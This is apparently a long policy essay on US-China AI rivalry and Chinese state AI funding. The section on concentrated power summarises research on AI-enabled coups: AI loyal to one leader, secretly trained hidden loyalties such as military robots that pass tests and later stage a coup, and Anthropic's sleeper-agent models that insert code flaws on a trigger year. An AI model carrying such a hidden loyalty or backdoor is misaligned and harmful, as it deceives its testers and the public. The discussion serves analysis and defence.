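Qian's other main claim is that nobody can say how large an American lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be that a larger lead is always better. American officials talk this way. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a podcast from June 2026, opens with clips of Treasury Secretary Bessent saying that China is "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race.

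Anthropic has set a goal of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028, but it hasn't promised that American labs could safely slow down once they reached it. Other estimates put the current lead at six to nine months, which would already be enough for a short delay if officials trusted it.

Qian concludes that "but China" is mainly a psychological problem, and that fear leads people to overreact to selective evidence. This explains why the fear persists despite so many benchmarks, but it doesn't fully answer the fear. Outsiders can only benchmark the models they can access, so the scores won't reassure someone who worries about a hidden Chinese programme. Her test also covers only a slowdown of months, perhaps a year or two, and China's electricity and engineering graduates could matter much more by 2035.

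### Whether China is racing for general AI

DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample to the claim that China is not in the race to build general AI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors at an online meeting in May 2026 that he was pursuing general AI, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). He said the company wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

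The report relies on one unnamed source, and founders often play up their ambitions when raising money. But Liang reportedly put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round, which suggests he is serious. The heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build general AI. Transformer discounts such statements because Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. DeepSeek's round of about 50 billion yuan, more than $7 billion, weakens that contrast, though American spending is still much larger.

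Companies and the state can have different aims, and in DeepSeek's case they seem to. The State Council wants cheap, dependable AI in phones, factories and government offices, while Liang wants to build the most intelligent model he can and appears to regard products as a distraction. These aims are compatible as long as DeepSeek's research also yields cheap models that other companies can use. They could conflict over chips, because chips used to answer customers' questions aren't available to train the next model. The party-state could then press companies to serve customers first, or decide that Liang was right and give him more chips.

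No government plan created OpenAI, and American officials don't all believe in the goal either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction". The United States is racing anyway, so official doubts don't show that a country isn't. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the real race as one between American companies. By that standard DeepSeek is racing too, though with far less compute.

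As far as its documents and spending show, China's government has not organised a race to general AI, but some Chinese companies are trying to build it and the government lets them. This is a narrower claim than these analysts sometimes make. The government's position could also change. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before general AI appeared in the 2026–2030 plan. The plan's wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful technology like electricity more than a superhuman mind. An order to gather the country's best chips in one or two labs would be a better sign of a change.

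### Whether adoption could still produce a dangerous lead

A country can gain power from a technology without having the best version of it. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing wants to dominate by getting its AI adopted, with models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. According to a JPMorganChase report, China might gain more data, influence over technical standards and geopolitical leverage if it became the main supplier of AI infrastructure to much of the developing world.

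China's leverage over a customer depends on what it supplies. A ministry in Nairobi could keep using a downloaded Chinese model after a quarrel with Beijing. Webster calls this freedom a Chinese "lead", because a more capable model doesn't help a customer who needs that independence if the model doesn't offer it. If the ministry instead relied on a rented Chinese cloud service, Chinese chips and Chinese engineers for repairs, Beijing could do it real harm by withdrawing them. Open models could lead customers into this dependence, but not necessarily.

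Adoption at home may matter more. AI Plus is meant to improve the factories and engineering that Bauschard accused Amodei of leaving out. If the programme worked, China could turn a new drone or missile design into thousands of weapons sooner than a rival with better AI models but fewer factories, even if China got the design later, by copying it or from an open model. This scenario is speculative, because nobody has shown how much AI has raised Chinese factory output, but it doesn't require China to win or even enter a race for general AI.

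This kind of advantage would probably build up over many years, and foreign governments could follow much of it in trade figures, factory output and arms production. They would have more time to respond than in the sudden speed-up that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. But export controls on advanced chips would do less to stop it, since many factory systems can run on older chips.

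## The view that concentrated power is dangerous whoever holds it

The first two views disagree about how likely China is to pull ahead and what a Chinese lead would mean. A third group cares less about which country leads than about how many people would control the leading AI. It argues that a few people whom nobody could stop would be dangerous whether they were in Beijing, the White House or the head office of an American company.

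In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson of the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy and his co-authors Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

### Why rulers have needed other people

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper, begins with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters need soldiers to occupy the ministries, technicians to keep the broadcasts running and officials to follow their orders afterwards. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained the president and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

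The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose a plan requires 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 1 in 23,000. With 50 people, it is about 60 per cent. Real people influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a plotter would still gain a lot from needing fewer helpers.

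A ruler already in office also depends on censors and camera-watchers, whom AI could replace, and on workers, who produce the wealth that the government taxes. Both groups can refuse to cooperate. If AI did the workers' jobs, the ruler would have less reason to keep them healthy, educated and content.

AI could weaken this check long before it replaced everyone. It would probably replace office workers first, since replacing soldiers would take many reliable robots. A government might therefore stop needing many of its clerks years before it could do without its army.

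### Three routes to a seizure of power

One of the three routes that Davidson and his co-authors describe is AI that is loyal to a single leader. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed, and have the systems take instructions from the top. This becomes dangerous when an instruction is illegal. A human official might refuse it, but an AI system refuses only if its developers have trained it to and nobody has since removed that training. It therefore matters a great deal who decides what the systems will refuse and who can change those decisions.

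Another route is hidden loyalty. The people who build an AI could secretly train it to serve them, then sell it to an army or a ministry that believes the AI will obey its orders. The paper gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could also pass on a hidden loyalty, so a few people could start the process and need no further help.

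Whether this could work depends largely on whether testers can find such a loyalty. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour, but inserting flaws into code is far simpler than plotting over months on someone's behalf.

The third route is exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government could keep sole access to an AI with superhuman skill in cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion or strategy. They could use it to gain power gradually until nobody could resist them. The faster AI improves, the greater the advantage a few months of private access would give them.

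Ordinary caution about releasing AI models can concentrate power further. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, it kept a tool for cyberattacks away from criminals, but it also gave a small group a capability nobody else had. Publishing the model would have ended that exclusivity but made the tool available to criminals. As a compromise, Davidson and his co-authors would share powerful systems with several parties who can watch one another.

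### What restrains China's leaders now

China has no independent court, legislature or press that could check the leadership. In March 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's two-term limit. The remaining checks are informal and depend on individuals.

Senior colleagues are one such check. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, his successor Hua Guofeng and a few allies had the leadership's guards arrest the Gang of Four, the radical faction that included Mao's widow. The guards could have sided with the Gang, but rivals in the Party could not win over machines that obeyed only one leader.

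Soldiers can refuse as well, though it doesn't always help. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more. If enough officers had refused, the leadership would have had no troops to send.

The public has some influence too. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against the strict Covid controls, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the controls the next month. But the virus was already spreading and the controls were expensive, so it is hard to say how much the protests contributed to the decision.

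All of these checks would weaken if AI replaced guards, soldiers and police, so it can be misleading to treat the party-state as one actor. AI loyal to Xi Jinping personally would threaten other Party leaders before it threatened anyone abroad, and they have good reason to want the Party's institutions to control such systems instead. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether those leaders could insist on this.

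Hidden loyalty should worry the leadership, because private companies build most of China's models. The Cyberspace Administration vets what chatbots tell the public, but this would be unlikely to uncover a hidden loyalty. Exclusive access is harder to get while Chinese developers publish so many of their models.

### Evidence from facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI has strengthened the Party's hold at home. They studied facial recognition, which police use to identify people in camera footage. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in the north-east ordered a system to cover at least 30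 million people.

The researchers first tested whether unrest led the police to buy more AI by comparing prefectures, the administrative areas just below provinces, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), security purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

That pattern alone could be misleading, since places heading for unrest might have been about to buy more anyway. The researchers therefore used weather that can affect whether people gather locally on days when protests break out elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm, for example, can do this but has no obvious direct effect on police purchasing. When they counted only the unrest that such weather predicted, the estimated effect of unrest was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

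To test whether the purchases worked, they then compared how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either.

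Nobody controlled the weather, but the police chose where to buy AI, and places that bought more may have differed in other ways. The result held when the researchers tested several alternative explanations, including past unrest and police hiring. The estimate for AI without cameras is still imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

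The measure of unrest is also broad. It comes from news reports and includes demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott, as well as protests, which make up only about a quarter of the events. A fall in reported unrest doesn't mean people have become happier with their government.

The study's findings on police staffing are the most relevant to Davidson's argument. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. AI seems to have reduced the need for patrols while increasing the need for people to interpret its output. This suggests that it replaced some human enforcers, but that police forces still depend heavily on them.

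Beraja and colleagues also found that the companies benefited. Two years after its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in similar areas. The researchers conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads the state to buy AI, the purchases lead to better AI, and better AI strengthens the state's control.

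The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They counted new products, most of which were modest improvements. Because they studied only facial recognition, they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

Police data may explain part of the gain. Street cameras collect far more footage of faces than most companies could gather themselves, and a company that works for the police can train its software on that footage. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared companies with police contracts in areas with many high-resolution cameras to those with contracts in areas with few. Both groups had won police work, so the comparison removes much of the advantage of simply having the state as a customer.

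Companies with access to more footage produced about two more commercial products over three years than companies with less. The researchers tested and ruled out money, reputation and political connections as explanations for the difference. But they inferred access from the number of cameras in an area and did not observe what each company received or used. In a summary on VoxChina, they write that the state's interest in surveillance can go together with promoting AI innovation, possibly at the expense of privacy. A company that profits from police data also has less reason to resist what the police want.

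The unrest and contract data in these studies end by 2020, before ChatGPT and the spread of large language models. Facial recognition can identify who was in a square, while a language model can read what people write, pick out complaints and draft a report for an official, which is closer to the office work a government depends on. The effect could therefore be larger now, but the data are too old to test this. The gain from police footage may not carry over to language models at all. Qian argues that surveillance data are a poor substitute for the material these models need.

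*Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, a later paper by Ma, Xu, You and Feng (2026), studies the effect of cameras on crime. Such research doesn't necessarily show whether surveillance makes a government harder to oppose, because a camera network could catch more thieves without having that effect.

### American companies and the American government

Inside an American AI company, the staff can be a stronger check than the formal rules. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff can also use this power against management. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse.

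Researchers have this power because a company cannot build its models without them. If AI took over most of the research, a chief executive could do without them. Fewer people would also be able to notice a hidden loyalty or warn the public about it. A lab that automates its own research may therefore unintentionally remove one of the main checks on its leaders.

A company could also gain power over the government that is supposed to regulate it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of AI policy in the United States, China and France, points out that a state can have full legal authority over a service and still be unable to change suppliers without disrupting it. Switching means retraining staff, moving data and possibly rewriting other software. If an army or tax office depended on one company's AI in this way, officials would find it hard to punish that company, even if the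 law allowed it.

The American government has many more formal checks on power than China's. Congress controls spending, judges can block orders, voters can remove the president, and state governments run elections. But people have to carry out what these institutions decide. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, a fellow Republican, to "find" 11,780 votes, and the official refused. American soldiers likewise have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders.

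A president with loyal AI in the army, the police and the civil service would need fewer people to go along with his orders. A court could still rule against him, but it has no troops to enforce the ruling. Amodei's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States matters even to people who reject his views on China, because it would keep human soldiers, who can refuse an order, wherever a president might try to use force against the public.

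### Whether the two systems are really alike

Many people would object that this view treats very different governments as the same. An American who discovers a plot can take it to a newspaper, a judge or an opposition politician, and each can act without the president's permission. A Chinese official who did the same would probably go to prison. They would argue that if one of the two countries is going to lead in AI, it should be the one whose leaders can still lose power.

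Tran's review suggests testing this by asking whether evidence of a mistake can reach someone with the authority to correct it, and whether a workable alternative is still available. Tran treats missing evidence as an open question and warns that English-language sources cover China unevenly. That warning is fair, because Chinese officials may correct more mistakes than foreigners hear about. But a government that corrects its own mistakes, as Beijing did over Covid, can also choose not to. The objection is right that the American system gives other people the power to force a correction.

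People who fear concentrated power reply that an AI race would weaken these checks. A government that believes it is in a race for survival will want to classify research, give a few companies special access and treat critics as security risks. American history partly supports them. The government hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress. After the attacks of September 2001, it secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans, and the public learned the extent of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents.

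The same case also supports the other side. After the leak, an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress voted to end it. These checks had failed for years before they worked, but China has nothing comparable.

But that recovery began when someone with access to the secret decided to reveal it. If AI systems had run the programme with only a handful of people in charge, the courts and Congress might have had no leak to act on. The American advantage is real today, but it depends partly on human cooperation that AI could replace. It is a good reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership, but it gives little reason to assume that American leadership would stay safe without new protections.

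### What they propose

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, and to have their systems audited for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's system had a hidden loyalty, the other suppliers' systems might detect it or refuse to cooperate.

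These measures would be easier to adopt in the United States than in China, because they rely on companies, auditors and legislators who can say no to the government. Chinese leaders might still want some of them. A leadership that fears a coup has good reason to look for hidden loyalties in the AI it buys for its army and to avoid depending on a single company, but much less reason to accept a rule that would let AI refuse the leadership's orders.

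The proposals also conflict with some plans for staying ahead of China. A Manhattan Project for AI would put the best systems, the best researchers and the most computing power under one chain of command, probably in secret. Even if it beat China, it would create most of the conditions that Davidson and his co-authors describe for a seizure of power. Keeping several competing labs would reduce that danger, but it would also give China more places to steal a model from.

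## How much of the money comes from the state, and what it buys

The Chinese state pays for much of the hardware behind AI but far less of the work on models. Since 2023, government guidance funds and similar state vehicles have supplied 47 per cent of equity investment in AI chips and servers. Banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14 per cent. The government's direct share is about 30 per cent in AI cloud computing, while private investors provide most of the money for models and applications. These are estimates by the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, as summarised in *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

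These figures cover only equity, meaning money that buys a share of a company. Big technology companies also spend their own profits and borrow from banks, and local governments give help that doesn't appear in any fund's records. Fortune (2026) lists cheaper electricity, discounted land and local subsidies for data centres. Nobody has a reliable total. The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) noted that Beijing had never given a clear figure for its overall investment in AI. Later estimates count very different things.

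### How the state filled the gap that foreign investors left

Foreign venture capital, which is money for young companies in exchange for shares, paid for much of China's first generation of internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. In 2018, deals with foreign investors made up 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture investment by value. By 2023 the share was about 20 per cent, according to *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, by Leia Wang, a researcher who interviewed Chinese investors and start-up staff. Funds that raise money in dollars shrank from nearly 14 per cent of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1 per cent by early 2025.

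The American and Chinese governments both helped drive American investors out. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. The order took effect only in January 2025, but many firms had cut back or left by then. Washington also threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges in a dispute over audits, and Beijing's treatment of Didi made it look as though Chinese regulators could make a New York listing risky too. Investors had much less reason to buy shares in Chinese companies if they could not expect to sell them to the public later.

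Chinese private investors could not take over, because rules from 2018 had restricted the wealth-management products that were their largest source of money. By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82 per cent of the new money going into funds. That share covers all industries. It rose partly because private contributions fell, so the state's own contribution did not necessarily grow at the same rate.

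### One yuan on its way to a company

In late 2025, China's Finance Ministry and National Development and Reform Commission launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan.

The national fund's managers rarely choose companies themselves. They pass the money to one of three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The regional fund passes it to a smaller sub-fund, typically run by a private venture capital firm, which buys shares in companies. Other investors add money along the way. Planners want the national fund's 100 billion yuan to draw in a trillion more.

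At the national level, the conditions on state money are mild. It has to go to industries on the state's priority list, and it can stay invested for 15 to 20 years.

Local officials are in more of a hurry, because they change posts every three to five years and want something to show when they are up for promotion. Many set a reinvestment requirement, which obliges a company to bring money back to the local economy in some form. Wang found that companies often put off longer-term work to meet such targets with quick, visible projects.

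Guangzhou, a southern city of about 19 million people, launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026. It is separate from the national chain but also invests through sub-funds. Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, reports that the city will contribute at most 35 per cent, and the city and its districts together at most 40 per cent. At least 12 billion yuan must therefore come from other sources. The first three sub-funds will hold between 500 million and 3 billion yuan each, so together they account for less than half of the 20 billion yuan.

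Guangzhou also set a minimum return of 4 per cent a year, which is more demanding than it sounds because venture investors expect many of their companies to fail. If the fund lost half of its money, the other half would have to almost triple in ten years to meet the target. An official who has to answer for that result will tend to prefer a company that already has customers.

The outside money, which Chinese officials call "social capital", often comes from state-owned companies or state banks, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). When a guidance fund claims to have attracted two yuan for each of its own, some of that money may therefore have moved from one arm of the state to another.

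The sub-funds' private managers impose the harshest condition, the buy-back clause. If a company misses a deadline for listing on a stock exchange, or a revenue or valuation target, it has to buy back the investor's shares and pay interest. At 8 per cent simple interest, for example, a company that took 100 million yuan and missed its deadline after five years would owe 140 million, probably when it could least afford it. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. Investors have begun to pursue founders' personal property and put those who cannot pay on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use the buy-back right once it applies, so those who wait longer could lose their claim.

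State funds can have investment horizons of up to 20 years, but by the time the money reaches a company, the horizon has often shrunk to three to five. That suits a data centre or a robot that is nearly ready to sell, but it is a poor fit for a lab that may spend years on research without results.

The party-state has less control over where the money goes than some fear. Beijing can name a priority and get thousands of officials and investors to act on it, but they then use the investment to pursue their own aims, such as winning a promotion, supporting a local project or selling early. The government does keep some control further down, as managers of guidance funds sometimes demand a say in every decision of the sub-funds they invest in, or choose the companies themselves.

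### The main national funds

The largest national fund for AI hardware is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The Finance Ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of its original money. Wang gives the following figures for its size.

| Fund | Date | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Build up Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers |
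| Big Fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Continue building the domestic chip industry |
| Big Fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Raise output of AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Back young companies across AI, from computing and data to robots and self-driving vehicles |
| National venture capital guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100 billion yuan, meant to mobilise 1 trillion | Back young companies in chips, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and other priority fields |

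The Big Fund's three phases come to about 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. Its investments include SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and the memory maker YMTC. Phase three alone is close to the $52.7 billion that the American CHIPS Act set aside for semiconductors, though the Act provides grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares and could get its money back.

Adding up the whole column would overstate the total, because some money would be counted twice. Part of the National AI Fund's money comes from phase three of the Big Fund. The three regional venture funds are registered at roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each, and some of that is the national fund's money.

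### Why the totals conflict

Two much larger numbers often appear in discussions of Chinese state funding. One is 7.7 trillion yuan, or about $1.1 trillion. Wang explains that the research firm Zero2IPO calculated it by adding up the registered capital of 2,178 guidance funds at the end of 2024. The total covers every industry and includes money that investors had pledged but not yet paid in, as well as funds for public-private infrastructure projects. Without the infrastructure funds, it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan in 2,023 funds, which had set out to raise 10.39 trillion.

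The other number, $912 billion, comes from the study by Beraja, Peng and their colleagues. It covers 1,863 government funds up to the middle of 2023, again across all industries, and the researchers calculate that 23 per cent of the money went to AI-related companies. But they describe the $912 billion in one place as the amount "invested" and in another as the funds' "total capital", which may include a lot of money that the funds have not invested.

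They also put the government funds' investment in AI companies from 2000 to 2023 at $184 billion, which is 20 per cent of $912 billion, not 23 per cent. The 23 per cent may be a share of only the money they could trace to a company, but they don't say so. The $184 billion is the best of these figures for AI because it counts investments in identified companies.

The 7.7 trillion yuan and the $912 billion can't be meaningfully added together. Both figures draw on Zero2IPO's data and cover many of the same funds, so the sum would count much of the money twice and mix promises with investments.

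The number of companies is confusing too. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, says that the money went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, then says that the researchers identified "over 9,000" AI firms. According to the paper itself, about 1.4 million firms mention AI or a related term in their official registration, and 9,623 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, received money from government funds. The search terms included "automation", "robotics" and "big data", so many of these firms probably had little to do with advanced AI, and the $184 billion is almost useless as a measure of spending on frontier models.

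### What happened to companies that took state money

Government funds placed 73 per cent of their money in other funds rather than directly in companies, so Beraja and his colleagues had to trace where it went. They matched commercial databases of investments with China's company register and followed the ownership records through up to four layers, until they had linked more than 90 per cent of the money to businesses that make or sell something. They then compared these investments with 331,302 records of private investments.

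State and private investors both backed 4,115 of the AI companies, and the state invested first in about 71 per cent of them. The order alone doesn't show whether officials were giving private investors a useful signal. Government funds may invest earlier in a company's life, and they are more active in poorer provinces where private funds are scarce.

The researchers therefore looked at companies that had received state money before any private money, to see which later attracted private investors. Private investment was 21 percentage points more likely to follow when a government fund from the company's own region had chosen it directly than when the money had come indirectly from a fund elsewhere. The difference was 23 points for companies with little software of their own and 14 points for those with more. This suggests that private investors paid attention to the officials' choice, especially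 when they had little other information about the company. They may have trusted the officials' judgement, or they may have wanted a company with political connections, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

Government funds tended to pick weaker companies. Before the funds first invested, the companies private funds chose had produced about three times as much AI software as those government funds chose. Afterwards, output grew by around 500 per cent at the state-backed companies and around 400 per cent at the privately backed ones.

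The first of these percentages looks larger because it is measured from a low starting point. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500 per cent, but it adds fewer products than one that goes from three to fifteen. By the end of 2023, privately backed companies had produced about 18 more software products than comparable companies without investors, while state-backed companies had produced about 7 more.

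The growth also doesn't prove that state money caused it. The researchers allowed for each company's age, location and earlier software, but they could not allow for a gifted founder or a big government order that a local official knew about. Their results suggest that officials used such knowledge to choose companies. Companies with a fund from their home region did better than others with a similar record, which the researchers take as a sign that local funds have information about companies that the data don't show. If officials can pick companies that are about to grow, those companies might have grown without state money. Settling the question would take something closer to an experiment, such as comparing companies that narrowly won and narrowly lost the same funding.

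The investment records also over-represent successful deals, because much of the information comes from the funds themselves. And a count of software products doesn't distinguish major advances from minor updates.

The study makes it harder to dismiss state investment as money for officials' friends. The researchers say the growth does not fit theories that stress corruption and waste. They also say more evidence is needed on whether the results justified the cost. Their data end before most of the recent spending on large language models.

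### What the companies spend themselves

The best source on the current boom is Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026. It covers 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and two AI labs, and projects capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as data centres and servers. Rhodium expects China's large cloud and telecoms companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

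One year of this spending is more than all three phases of the Big Fund combined. The entire National AI Fund would cover about 6 per cent of that year's spending. The total includes spending by China's three big state-owned telecoms operators, but the largest part of the increase in 2026 comes from ByteDance, a private company.

This spending now exceeds the cash the companies bring in. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan left after investment in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they were 16 billion yuan short. Their main businesses depend on Chinese households, which are spending cautiously.

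Bank loans make up part of the difference. They could be hidden state support, because the government owns most of China's big banks. Huxiu reports that Tencent pays about 2.8 per cent on long-term loans in yuan, against an average of 4.4 per cent that the big American cloud companies pay on long-term bonds. But Tencent and Baidu pay only about 2.6 per cent on their yuan bonds, so low interest rates in China explain the cheap loans at least as well as favours from state banks do.

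Rhodium estimates that all of China's AI models together earn about $10.7 billion a year at current rates, which is less than 8 per cent of this year's capital spending (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres last for years and AI also helps other parts of a business. Tencent, for instance, credits AI with part of a 22 per cent rise in its advertising revenue. Companies in both countries are spending ahead of revenue in the hope of future customers, but the gap is wider in China. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year, or 13 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that American companies are putting into data centres in 2026.

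The independent labs are the most exposed. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion from private investors and share sales in the first eight months of 2026. But the STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, has fallen 43 per cent since late July. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that these labs have to keep releasing new models to raise the money they need to carry on.

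Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks that a lack of money will probably limit Chinese AI more than a lack of chips in the long run, but Wang concludes that money is plentiful and that Chinese AI companies mainly lack customers. They are looking at different parts of the industry. State funds have put more into robots and data centres than those businesses can use, while a handful of frontier labs face training bills that grow faster than their revenue. The labs' problem matters more for whether China leads in frontier AI.

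The party-state could pay those bills, but Rhodium expects even a more aggressive state effort to concentrate on chips rather than labs. One practical reason, according to Huxiu, is that a bank can accept servers as security for a loan but not the knowledge of a few hundred researchers. DeepSeek is already an exception, as it is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. If several other labs began to rely on the state for their computing costs, the division between public hardware and private models would no longer hold.

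### How this compares with American funding

China has lost the lead in AI start-up funding that it held in 2017, when the United States had 38 per cent of the world total. Stan puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China.

State money narrows this gap but comes nowhere near closing it. American private investors put more into AI in that year alone than the $184 billion that Beraja and his colleagues traced from Chinese government funds over more than two decades. The two figures are based on different definitions of AI, but this probably favours China, because the Chinese figure uses a broad list of "AI firms".

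Chinese start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year before. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the same quarter, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Anthropic raised over $80 billion in its first public share sale in November, according to a New York Times report cited in United Daily News' *屋漏偏逢連夜雨* (2026). The Big Fund has taken three phases and more than ten years to raise a little more than that.

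The gap in construction is smaller. Rhodium puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* forecasts less than a tenth for 2026, but it counts only the big technology companies, while Rhodium includes the telecoms operators.

A dollar also buys different amounts in the two countries. Land, construction work and engineers cost less in China, so the same budget pays for more buildings and staff. But the best chips cost more there. United Daily News mentions an advanced Nvidia server on a Chinese resale site for almost $3 million, around eight times the American price.

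### Waste, and the example of electric cars

Much of the state's money has paid for things that were not needed. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the finished sites have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and developers have dropped more than 100 projects. After the industry ministry declared humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, local governments set up funds for them, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

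Wang argues that this is how Chinese industrial policy works, and that electric cars show why Beijing tolerates it. About 500 electric-vehicle companies were founded between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences. Around 400 closed when the government began to withdraw the subsidies and competition intensified. Investors lost a lot of money, but the survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply, and China gained a leading export industry. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars worldwide, against Tesla's 1.64 million.

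The example is weaker than it first appears, because BYD, the best-known winner, wasn't one of the 500 newcomers. It was already making batteries in the 1990s and cars in the early 2000s, though it also benefited from the subsidies. Similarly, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, not a guidance fund, and it did more for China's standing in AI than most of the companies that officials had chosen. The subsidies may still have helped both industries by training engineers and supporting suppliers, but nobody knows how either would have developed without them.

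AI has followed part of the same path. Wang writes that the price war among model developers cut the cost of using their models by more than 90 per cent, which helps the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy. Foreign sales are growing too, and MiniMax earned 61 per cent of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. But unlike BYD's customers, users of an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing. Chinese labs could therefore win a large share of the world's users and still be unable to pay for their next models.

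Wasted computing power is also harder to replace than wasted money. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the rush to build similar models a significant waste of resources, "particularly computing power". When a car company fails, a rival can take over its factory and workers. But chips that have spent a year training a chatbot far behind the country's best are a year older, and China cannot easily buy more of the most advanced ones. Spreading chips across so many companies encouraged competition, but it is an odd way to try to build the most powerful model.

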